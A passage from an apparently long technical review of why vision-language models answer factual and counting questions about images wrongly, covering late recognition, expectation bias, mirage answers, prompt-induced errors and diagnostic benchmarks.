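Venhoff and colleagues then examined three LLaVA models with large gaps, along with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They added random noise to the name or the image and estimated how much each part of each layer contributed to the resulting change in the answer. In all the text backbones, the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the last token mattered. When given an image, Gemma and Qwen used the same two places, but the LLaVA models used only the later one. The analysis covered only questions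 the models had answered correctly, so the LLaVA models can evidently recall some facts without the early-layer lookup.

The researchers then tested whether the missing lookup caused the errors. If it did, supplying the lookup's results should correct them. For each LLaVA model, they chose 100 questions that the model got wrong and its backbone got right. They ran the backbone on the version of each question with the name and saved the outputs of its early MLPs at the name. Then they inserted those outputs into the early layers of the LLaVA model while it processed the photograph.

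It corrected 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when the same outputs were inserted at a randomly chosen position. This is good evidence that the LLaVA models lack something that the early layers of their backbones provide. However, about two-thirds of the errors remained, and the 35% is a somewhat favourable figure because the researchers calculated which position would push the answer most strongly towards the backbone's and reported the range of layers that worked best.

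To find out when the identity appears, Venhoff and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict the subject of the image from the model's internal state at the words of the question. They used 2,500 images from 50 categories. In the LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, they did well at every layer. A classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, so this result is stronger evidence when combined with the causal test than alone.

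Cohen and colleagues reached a similar result for LLaVA-1.5-7B by replacing its internal representation of one image, such as a photograph of LeBron James, with that of another, such as the Spotify logo, partway through the computation. When they made the swap at or before layer 14, the model always named the second subject. It usually named the first only when they made the swap at about layer 20 or later. The model therefore takes the identity from the image mainly in its middle layers.

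### Why writing the name restarts the lookup

If a model recognises the glacier only in a late layer but writes "Perito Moreno Glacier" before answering, those words pass through every layer, as if the user had typed them. The early MLPs can then add the fact about Argentina, and the model can use it when it writes the answer.

Venhoff and colleagues tested this by asking the models to describe the image, identify the subject, summarise what they knew about it and then answer. In the text versions, the models also had to summarise what they knew before answering. The table gives the scores with this chain-of-thought prompting and the changes from the scores without it.

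| Model | Name in text, with thinking | Change | Photograph, with thinking | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 46% | +5 | 28% | +5 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 45% | +4 | 30% | +6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35% | +5 | 18% | −1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45% | +1 | 37% | +9 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 72% | +4 | 71% | +15 |
| Pixtral-12B | 45% | +4 | 48% | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35% | +5 | 43% | +15 |
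| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52% | +3 | 56% | +3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | +4 | 77% | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% | +4 | 70% | +7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | +7 | 57% | +11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41% | +1 | 46% | +6 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | +2 | 79% | +6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 42% | +6 | 40% | +9 |

Thinking raised accuracy by about 8 points on average with the photograph and 4 with the name. The mechanism predicts this larger gain with photographs. Pixtral-Large fits the prediction best, as the gap between its accuracy with the name and with the photograph shrank from 12 points to 1.

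Other models fit this explanation less well. LLaVA-MORE-8B had the largest gap, and thinking left it at 18 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%, which Venhoff and colleagues attributed to less structured responses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 28% to 43%, although it had almost no gap to close and the classifiers had found the identity in its early layers. Restarting a late lookup can't explain most of that gain. The prompt may have helped by making the model write out related facts before it answered.

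Something very similar happens when models read printed text. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) gave models images of passages containing the answer to a question. At one print size, Qwen3-VL-8B could transcribe the answer for 84% of the questions. On those questions, it scored 66.4% when working from its own transcript but 55.7% from the image. Shi traced the model's layers and found that 81% of what the answer drew from the image reached it before the printed characters had become recognisable as words inside the model.

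Models trained to think had smaller gaps or none, and they usually quoted the passage before answering. When Shi made GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking skip its thinking, an 11-point gap appeared. Among current models, the gap was 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and zero for Gemini 4. These questions test whether a model can use what it has read, not whether it can recall a stored fact, but putting the content into words helps in the same way.

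### Problems with the timing explanation

If late recognition causes the gap, subjects that a model recognises early should show a smaller gap. Cohen and colleagues tested this in the two LLaVA-MORE models by freezing the image's representation at an early layer and checking which subjects the model could still name. The gap was no smaller for those subjects. With the CLIP encoder, the drop from name to image was 18.2 points for them and 15.4 for the rest. With SigLIP, it was 18.3 and 17.0. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the subject early but fail to pass its identity to the words of the question in time.

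Copying late image representations back into earlier layers should also help, as it did in the text experiments. Venhoff and colleagues tried this on their LLaVA questions and corrected only 13%, slightly fewer than they corrected by inserting the backbone's outputs at random. In the two smaller models they copied from layers 6 to 16, which may be before the identity has fully formed. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) searched for the best layers. This closed about 32% of the gap between image and text across five tasks, but added only 0.3 to 2.4 points on factual recall.

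Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found clearer signs of slow recognition using false statements. They told models, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked where it is, using either its name or a picture. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma 3 12B gave its stored answer to only 2% of questions that named the building, but to 83% of those that pictured it. Copying image representations from late layers into the first layer made the models accept the false statement almost as often as they did with names. Paraselli and colleagues conclude that the models recognise a pictured subject too slowly to connect it with the statement and suppress the stored fact.

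Their results also complicate the original account. When they disabled early MLPs at the image tokens, the models gave the stored fact less often, so the early layers of these models do look up facts from images. Venhoff and colleagues could read the identity from every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Paraselli and colleagues found signs of slow recognition in both. Thinking didn't reliably help, and gaps of 16 to 31 points between pictures and names remained in the three models they tested.

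Another possibility is that the image arrives in the wrong form rather than too late. Venhoff and colleagues found almost no similarity between the adapter's output in LLaVA models and the language model's representations of single words. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image tokens with words in the context of whole captions and found meaningful matches for 68% of the image tokens, averaged over 15 models and all layers. Image tokens in the early layers most resembled text from the middle layers. If the early MLPs respond to names in the form that text has in the first layers, they may not respond to image tokens that already resemble partly processed text. However, the matches were mostly descriptions such as "building with many stories", so they don't show that the specific identity is available early.

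### How much the explanation covers

The gap is large mainly in models built by attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model with relatively little further training. It was at most 4 points in the native models and in Qwen2.5-VL. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports larger drops, of about 8 to 28 points, from text to image questions about cultural objects and practices, with GPT-5.2 dropping the most. That comparison appears to include things the models failed to recognise, so it isn't comparable with the figures from Venhoff and colleagues. Such failures are common. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, attribute most errors in four recent thinking models to misnaming the subject.

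Even with the name in text, the models in the main comparison missed between 23% and 70% of the questions, and between 21% and 65% with thinking. Late recognition can't explain these errors, because there was no image to recognise. Some may be recall failures, which text models also have, and others may occur because the weights don't contain the fact. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 81 of every 100 photograph questions wrong, and its text backbone would have got 70 wrong. For GPT-4o the figures were 27 and 23.

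Missing knowledge can account for a larger share of errors when the facts are obscure. *GraphSeer* (2026), which describes a system for linking photographs to a database of facts, tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of 500 questions. The model named the subject for 35% and 47% of them. Under strict marking, which required an answer to match one of those held back for the test, it answered 6% and 11% correctly from the photograph, and only 8% and 14% when the question supplied the name.

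## The view that expectation overrides the image

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed five leading models of 2025 a photograph of a three-legged chicken and asked, "How many legs does this animal have?" Four answered "two" and the fifth answered "four". Missing knowledge can't explain these mistakes, because the models have learned how many legs a chicken normally has and all three legs are visible in the photograph. (This study is separate from *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, whose first author is also named Vo.)

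A third view of hallucination is that models often answer from what they already know when they should rely on the image. For example, a model recognises a chicken, recalls that chickens have two legs and answers "two", even if the image shows a different number. GPT-4V made the same kind of error when it said Delaware was farthest north on a map that placed it elsewhere.

### Why training leaves room for not looking

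Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer A, given a question Q and an image V. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. The gap between their average training losses is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q,V) = I(A;V | Q)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The gap is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

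For some questions, ignoring the image barely increases a model's training loss. Suppose the answer is "two" in 999 of every 1,000 training examples that ask how many legs a chicken has. A model that always answers "two" without looking has a loss within about 0.011 bits per question of the best possible. If the question is whether the chicken faces left or right, and both are equally common, ignoring the image adds a full bit to the loss. Training therefore strongly favors looking at the image in the second case and barely favors it in the first. This explains how a habit of not looking could survive training, but only experiments can show whether models have it.

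### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

Vo and colleagues made small changes to images of well-known subjects. They gave 23 birds a third leg and 68 mammals a fifth, put a fourth stripe on the Adidas logo, added or removed a star or stripe on national flags, and changed the pieces on chessboards and the number of rows or columns on game boards. They also redrew optical illusions so that the well-known answer was wrong, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

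The counting questions used neutral wording, such as "Count the legs of this animal." On 66 unaltered images, all five models correctly named the subject and gave its usual count every time. The table shows their results on the main test.

| Subject | Correct | Expected wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
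| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average | 17.1% | 75.7% |

The illusions raise the average because their questions are yes-or-no and about half of the illusions kept their original form. Without them, average accuracy is about 11%. Unlike the other subjects, the grids could not have been memorised by any model. Their expected answer comes from the neighbouring cells, so expectation can come from the image as well as from internal knowledge.

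The models also did badly on altered images when asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", answering 25% correctly, compared with 100% for the originals. Some of those errors are debatable, since a logo with an extra stripe might still count as an Adidas logo. The errors were less debatable in a side-by-side test, where the models noticed that the original and altered animals had different numbers of legs in only 12% of pairs. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time.

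#### Looking again, hints and tools

Asking the models to double-check their answers raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised it by 1.9.

A stronger hint helped one model much more than another. Vo and colleagues showed two models labelled examples of a normal and an altered animal, then warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. The share of its answers that gave the usual number of legs fell from 97% to 13%, but most of its answers were now other wrong counts.

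Tools for cropping and zooming helped little overall, raising o4-mini's accuracy from 23.2% to 25.1%. The model used them on only about 30% of the questions and got 52% of those right. That figure probably overstates the benefit, since the model chose when to use the tools and may have picked questions where they would work. Even with the tools, it scored only 8% on animals.

#### Newer models

The effect is smaller in later models but still large. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered images. The models' average multiple-choice accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. In about 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count. Removing a part fooled them more often than adding one, so a dog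 with three legs is harder for them than a dog with three tails.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that warning models that some images had unusual counts raised average accuracy by 4.3 points. Turning on thinking raised it by 3.8 points in the four models they tested with thinking on.

### A hallucination test with most of the image removed

If models rely on expectation, their scores should drop little when part of the image is removed. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested this on POPE, the yes-or-no test for objects, by randomly deleting image tokens between the vision encoder and the language model. With 75% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about three points. Two larger models scored slightly higher with 25% of the tokens gone than with all of them.

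This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models ignore the image. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining tokens may still describe much of the deleted area, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. Blacking out 75% of the image before encoding avoids that problem, and it lowered the accuracy of seven models by 14 to 19 points. With no image at all, their accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, about what guessing would give, so the models clearly use the image on POPE.

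However, models often don't use the part of the image that matters. Lan and colleagues asked models whether an object was in an image after using an image editor to replace it with something unrelated. The right answer was now "no", but six models still answered "yes" to between 27% and 63% of the questions. Without an image, the models had little preference for either answer, so the rest of the scene, rather than the question, must have led them to answer "yes". For example, a baseball field suggests a baseball glove.

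POPE scores therefore show that a model can recognize the type of scene, but not that it has checked the image for the object. A technique claimed to reduce hallucination could raise the score by improving guesses from the scene. The benchmark does include questions about absent objects that often appear in similar scenes, but its photographs mostly show ordinary scenes where the surroundings are a good guide to which objects are present.

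### Answers about images that do not exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image attached. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. When the prompt included the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

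When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it often named heart attacks, melanoma and other serious conditions. The invented details therefore don't simply follow what is most common in the world. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that pictures tend to enter training data because they show something noteworthy, so when a scan is missing, the model describes one that shows disease.

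Models can also score well on questions about images they haven't been shown. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy without the images. A small text-only model, trained on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on a held-out test.

Some of this success is luck. To build cleaner tests, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But three models guessing independently would eliminate about 58% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75³) and 49% of five-option ones, so well under three-quarters of the questions can be answered from the text alone.

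A mirage also doesn't show that expectation overrides an image, since no image is present. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same behaviour when there was an image. It labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. Simple classifiers could partly detect these cases from the model's internal activity, with 72% to 75% accuracy on radiology questions in two models. The label is imperfect, because a model that uses the image will also give the same answer when the image confirms what it expected. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesise that some mirages come from text patterns and others from a false internal picture.

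Changing the training data provides better evidence that training causes mirages. Ordinary training data contains no blank or mismatched images, so models don't learn how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues added such images, with refusal as the correct response. Across ten models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The added training also caused some refusals on valid images, at rates from 3.5% to 25% in four training runs of one model.

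### When the prompt supplies the wrong expectation

The misleading expectation can also come from the user. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that correctly counted three waterlilies when asked how many were in an image, but described four when asked to describe the four waterlilies in it. The model was copying the number from the prompt, not overriding the image with stored knowledge, since nothing about the world makes four waterlilies more likely than three.

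The experiment tested three models of about seven billion parameters, using only images that each model had counted correctly. The prompt then overstated the count by one to five. When images showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count but followed the prompt in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they followed the prompt up to 80% or 90% of the time, and one model described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

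The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, the units that together carry out attention in each layer. They switched off heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with its average, and noted which changes made the model return to the true count. Finally, they switched off the most influential heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models.

| Model | Followed the prompt, before | After | Gave the true count, before | After |
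| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers changed little, and the models' ordinary counting barely got worse. The same heads also mattered when the prompt gave the wrong colour for an object. Many of them are in the first layers of the language model. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which have different vision encoders but share a language model, have the same top two heads. The copying therefore seems to come mainly from the language model, and the models still had enough visual information to recover the true count in most cases.

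### More knowledge can make these errors worse

When a model is shown an Adidas logo altered to have a different number of stripes, it can answer "three" from memory only because it has learned how many the real logo has. Supplying the fact would correct an error caused by missing knowledge, but this error occurs because the model relies on a fact it has already learned instead of the image.

Naming the person or landmark usually raised accuracy in the tests of recall. But when Vo and colleagues named the altered subject in the question, for example by writing "the left Nike shoe" instead of "the left shoe", average accuracy in two models fell from 18.4% to 13.7%. Alzahrani and colleagues found almost no change when they replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal", perhaps because the models had already recognised the parrot. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes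 the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models, which tend to know more, make these errors more often. Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected but wrong answer 53% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 68% with 72 billion. Pixtral showed a similar rise. But in *CounterCount*, larger models were less biased in every open model family except Gemma 3. Extra knowledge can strengthen the expectation, but larger models may also read images more accurately.

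Training can reduce the errors without adding facts about the world. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that training two Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn animals raised their accuracy on Vo and colleagues' images of altered animals from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Gains on other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

### Ignoring the evidence or not having enough

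A model might also fall back on expectation because it can't see well enough, which would be a reasonable thing to do. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, studied this by giving four models an image and a text passage that supported different answers. They found that a simple formula predicts which answer a model prefers:

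s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here s is the logarithm of the odds of the passage's answer. e_T and e_V measure how strongly the passage and the image each support that answer, and e_V is negative when the image supports the other answer. β_T and β_V measure how much the model relies on each source, and π₀ is its preference before it gets either. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on examples with at most one degraded source, then used them to predict results on new examples in which both could be degraded. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma 3. Blurring the image weakened e_V and shifted answers towards the text.

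The same arithmetic applies to the chicken, although the experiment didn't test conflicts with stored knowledge alone. Suppose that before a model processes the image, it assigns two legs 1,000 times the probability of three, and its view of the legs then favours three by 100 to 1. Even if it weighs the image fully, the odds are still 10 to 1 in favour of two. The model gets the answer wrong despite using the image correctly, and a sharper view of the legs would fix the error.

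Several results fit this explanation. People who saw the altered animals for only 0.2 seconds counted correctly 50% of the time. Models followed the waterlily-style prompts more often at higher counts, where they were also less confident of the true number. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their images, expected wrong answers fell by 41 points, but accuracy rose by only 21. The other 20 points became different wrong answers, so the models often still miscounted when they stopped giving the expected answer.

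Other results suggest that vision encoders capture evidence that the full models don't use. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in a small LLaVA-OneVision model, and it told four-legged animals from five-legged ones with 95% accuracy. The full model scored 50%, answering "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. The classifier may have detected traces of image editing as well as legs. The full model also scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, so poor counting explains part of its failure. But it did better on rectangles than on legs, and rectangles have no usual number for it to default to.

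Both explanations probably contribute, in proportions that vary by task. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) finds that models tend to follow whichever source they are more certain about, but that each model also has its own bias towards text or images. According to *Which Source Wins?* (2026), how far models shift away from a degraded image depends on the task and the model.

### A rival explanation or different errors?

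Expectation explains the errors on altered animals and logos better than missing knowledge does, since the models had passed a test on the originals. Missing knowledge better explains the error on the freesia in WorldVQA, because a model that never learned the flower's name cannot find it by examining the image more closely. The two views mostly describe different errors, since expectation accounts for many visual hallucinations and missing knowledge for many factual ones.

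Missing knowledge and expectation can both play a part when a model gives something the wrong name. The model that called Mukden Palace the Forbidden City may not have known what Mukden Palace looks like, which would explain why it didn't give the right name. Expectation would explain why it chose the most famous Chinese palace instead of answering "I don't know". Teaching the model to rely less on expectation might stop it from naming the wrong palace, but it would still need to learn what Mukden Palace looks like to identify it.

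## Tests that separate not seeing, not knowing and not recalling

A model that wrongly places Mukden Palace in Beijing may not have recognised the palace in the photograph, may never have learned where the palace is, or may have learned this and failed to recall it. Researchers can often tell these causes apart by asking the model a few more questions about the same photograph.

### A decision tree for wrong answers

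In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo and colleagues (not the team that tested the three-legged chickens) arranged such questions in a decision tree. For each photograph, they put a model through up to three steps:

1. **Recognition check.** They ask whether the place in the image is Mukden Palace, then repeat the question with three wrong names drawn at random from the same category. The model passes only if it answers "yes" to the right name and "no" to the other three. If it fails, the label is "unknown entity".
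2. **Original question.** A model that passes gets the original question, such as "In what country is this complex located?" If it answers correctly, the process ends there.
3. **Question with the name.** If the answer is wrong, they ask again with the name written into the question and the photograph still attached. A correct answer now gets the label "unrecallable fact", and another wrong one gets "unknown fact".

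A model that always answered "yes" would fail every time, because it would also accept the three wrong names. A model that answered "yes" at random with probability q would pass with probability q(1 − q)³, which is at most about 11%.

The tree also has a branch for poor images. Vo and colleagues made these images by blurring and compressing photographs until the model stopped recognising the subject, so the shares below exclude them.

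The questions came from two existing collections. PopVQA supplied 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, such as which instrument the musician in the picture plays. The other 2,116 are about plants and animals, such as where a certain tree frog lives. Vo and colleagues had already removed yes-or-no questions and any question that at least one model answered correctly when the photograph was replaced by a blank white image, so the remaining questions are harder than average.

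They tested Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives the lowest and highest share among the four models.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Correct | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

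"Unknown fact" was the most common kind of failure in both collections, and it was more common for plants and animals, where the questions ask for details such as the height range of a tree. The share of unknown entities varied most between models.

### Repairing each kind of failure

If the labels identify real causes, a different repair should work for each. Vo and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the helper:

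- For an unknown entity, GPT-5 named and briefly described the subject.
- For an unknown fact, it supplied one to three short facts about the subject.
- For an unrecallable fact, it only rewrote the question to include the name, using the name that the tested model itself had given.
- For a degraded image, it generated a clearer version.

The tested model then answered again, and its accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points across the eight combinations of model and question set. The largest gain was for Qwen3-VL-8B on plants and animals, from 6.3% to 45.6%. In most combinations, questions treated as unknown facts contributed the largest part of the gain.

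This shows that outside facts help a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that the facts were missing from the weights. Unknown facts were already the largest group, so they could contribute most to the improvement. Supplying a fact would also repair a recall failure, because the model could read the answer instead of recalling it.

The way Vo and colleagues chose repairs adds to the doubt. They wanted a system that could act before the model answered, so instead of using the labels from the follow-up questions directly, they trained small classifiers to predict those labels from the model's internal state. The classifiers were useful for predicting whether the model would recognise the subject, but barely better than chance at telling unknown facts from unrecallable ones (53.5 out of 100, where random guessing scored 49.8). In many cases of failed recall, the system therefore probably supplied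 facts the model already knew, and the resulting gains counted towards unknown facts.

### Three benchmarks from early 2025

Three benchmarks published in February and March 2025 had already split questions into a part that tests seeing and a part that tests knowing. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The simplest design is that of Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*. Each of its 500 questions exists in two versions. One shows a picture of a toy train and asks when the animated series featuring "this train" was first released. The other has no picture and asks about the series featuring "the little train Thomas". The score on the text version measures knowledge. To measure seeing, Wang and colleagues use the relative drop between the two:

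relative drop = (text score − image score) ÷ text score

The last column below is a further calculation from their scores. It gives the share of failures, including refusals, that would remain if a written description replaced the image, assuming that a model never gets the image version right and the text version wrong.

| Model | Text version | Image version | Relative drop | Failures that remain |
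| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 67.6% | 12.9% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.4% | 61.4% | 20.7% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.8% | 64.0% | 12.1% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.4% | 51.2% | 19.2% | 75% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.0% | 37.0% | 40.3% | 60% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43.2% | 24.8% | 42.6% | 76% |

More than half of the failures would remain in all six models. GPT-4o's score fell to 56.6% with text and 37.2% with images on the 129 hardest questions, so both parts were harder.

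The relative drop can reflect failures of recall as well as failures of seeing. As the recall tests described earlier show, a model may recognise Thomas in the picture and still fail to recall the year, which would count as a failure of vision. The measure is also unreliable when a model treats the two versions differently. QVQ-72B-Preview declined to answer 45% of the text questions but almost none of the image questions, so it scored higher with images. Wang and colleagues therefore left it out of the comparison.

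SimpleVQA avoids part of this problem by asking for the subject's name in a separate question. Cheng and colleagues attribute an error to poor image understanding if the model can't name the subject, and to missing background knowledge if it still answers wrongly when given the name. An error can meet both conditions. On their two-step questions, 88% of GPT-4o's failures remained after the name was supplied, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 67% for InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, by the same calculation as in the table above.

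Cheng and colleagues also gave text-only models the correct names instead of the images. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 62.7% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 55.0%. Both models reason before answering, but each still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

*ChineseSimpleVQA* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has two questions about each of 1,100 images, mostly from the Chinese Wikipedia's picture of the day. The first asks for the subject of the image, and the second asks for a fact about that subject. GPT-4o named 77.5% of the subjects and answered 59.1% of the factual questions correctly. The best of the 35 models, o1-preview, named 79.1% and answered 68.8%.

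Some models were better at answering the factual question than at naming the subject. The 90-billion-parameter Llama model named 37.2% of the subjects but got 46.2% of the facts right. Gu and colleagues explain that a model can, for example, misidentify a spider but still name its order correctly, because all spiders belong to the same order.

Gu and colleagues took each model's wrong factual answers and checked whether the model had named the subject correctly. Four of the stronger models, including o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had done so in more than half of these cases. Weaker models such as GLM-4V-9B had misnamed the subject in most of theirs. Better models therefore seem to be limited more by what comes after recognition. However, Gu and colleagues didn't ask the factual question again with the name supplied, so their test can't separate facts a model lacks from facts it fails to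 recall. The third step of the decision tree was designed to make that distinction.

### Agreeing to a name is easier than producing it

Vo and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions for the recognition check because open answers are hard to mark. A model might give an alias, part of a name or a broader category. However, the yes-or-no check is easier than naming. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses three formats of increasing difficulty: judging whether a statement is true, choosing from several options, and answering without options.

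The difference can be very large. In the decision tree study, the four models passed the yes-or-no check on 74% to 94% of the questions about plants and animals. In *FishNet++* (Khan, Radwan and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-VL correctly identified the fish in 6.2% of images of the better-represented species and 0.2% of images of rare ones. The question format probably accounts for much of the gap, though fish may also be harder than the plants and animals in the other study.

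Random wrong names make the check even easier to pass. Suppose a model sees a pale tussock moth but recognises it only as a moth. If the wrong names are a beetle, a dragonfly and a grasshopper, it can reject all three and accept "pale tussock moth" without knowing the species. The tree then counts the moth as recognised. If the model later gives the right native area when the question names the species, the tree labels the failure an "unrecallable fact", although the model never identified the species from the image. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass the check with too coarse an idea of the subject to answer the question.

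The true share of naming failures is therefore probably higher than the tree study found. At most about 35% of the errors in that study involved unknown entities. Min and colleagues instead checked which subject each model identified in its thinking, and traced 76% of errors in four thinking models to misrecognition. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the test format may explain only part of the difference.

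### Two ways of not seeing

A model can also fail to see because it loses the necessary detail while processing the image, or because the detail is present inside the model but doesn't affect the answer. One way to tell which happened is to test the visual features directly. Yu and colleagues check whether the features can separate, for example, bird species, and compare this with the model's answers in words. For satellite and aerial images, they concluded that the main weakness was in connecting the features to the right concepts, not in telling the images apart.

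In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each kind of failure occurs. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. In one example, a traffic light is red and the model answers "green". To look for evidence of "red", they converted the model's internal representation of the part of the image showing the light into a ranking of words at each layer, and checked whether "red" ranked above other colours. A simple classifier then combined information from the layers to predict whether the model had encoded both the object and its colour.

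By this measure, the right evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The classifier makes mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also worked out a lower limit. Let a be the share of errors where the classifier finds no evidence, and b the same share after they make the object harder to see, for instance by blurring it. They assume that where evidence is truly missing, the classifier finds none at a rate of at least b. The truly missing share can then be no more than a/b, which gives

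share present but unused ≥ 1 − a/b

For example, if a were 16% and b were 70%, the evidence would be present in at least 77% of errors. The actual lower limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

Veikherman and colleagues then increased the models' attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often where the classifier had found evidence as where it hadn't, which supports the distinction between the two kinds of error. The results concern everyday properties such as colour, so they apply to visual hallucination but don't show that a model has encoded the details that separate one moth species from another.

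### How much could thinking repair?

The tree makes it possible to estimate how much better recall could achieve. Take 100 questions with the following invented results, which are similar to those for the celebrities and landmarks:

| Outcome | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 30 |
| Unknown entity | 15 |
| Unknown fact | 37 |
| Unrecallable fact | 18 |

If thinking led the model to write the name before answering, and this repaired every unrecallable fact, accuracy would rise from 30% to 48% but no further. On the real questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the same calculation gives the four models ceilings of roughly 40% to 54%.

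Better naming would raise the maximum score slightly. The model recognises 85 of the 100 subjects and, once it has the name, can answer the questions about 48 of them, or 56%. At the same rate for the 15 it doesn't recognise, perfect naming would add about 8 correct answers, for a total of 56, and the other 44 questions would still need new facts. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a model is likely to know less about things it can't recognise.

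These ceilings depend on the labels being right, and some of the 18 "unrecallable" facts may not be recall failures. A name can hint at the answer, and a model's answer can also change by chance. If a model has the same probability p of answering correctly with or without the name, it will be wrong without the name and then right with it p(1 − p) of the time, which is 25% when p is one half. Asking the original question twice would show how many answers change by chance.

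The 37 "unknown" facts are uncertain in the other direction. Vo and colleagues assigned this label without having the models think first, and they say that it doesn't prove a fact is missing from the weights. Some of these facts might come out after a few sentences of thinking. If a share r of them would, the ceiling becomes

48 + 37r

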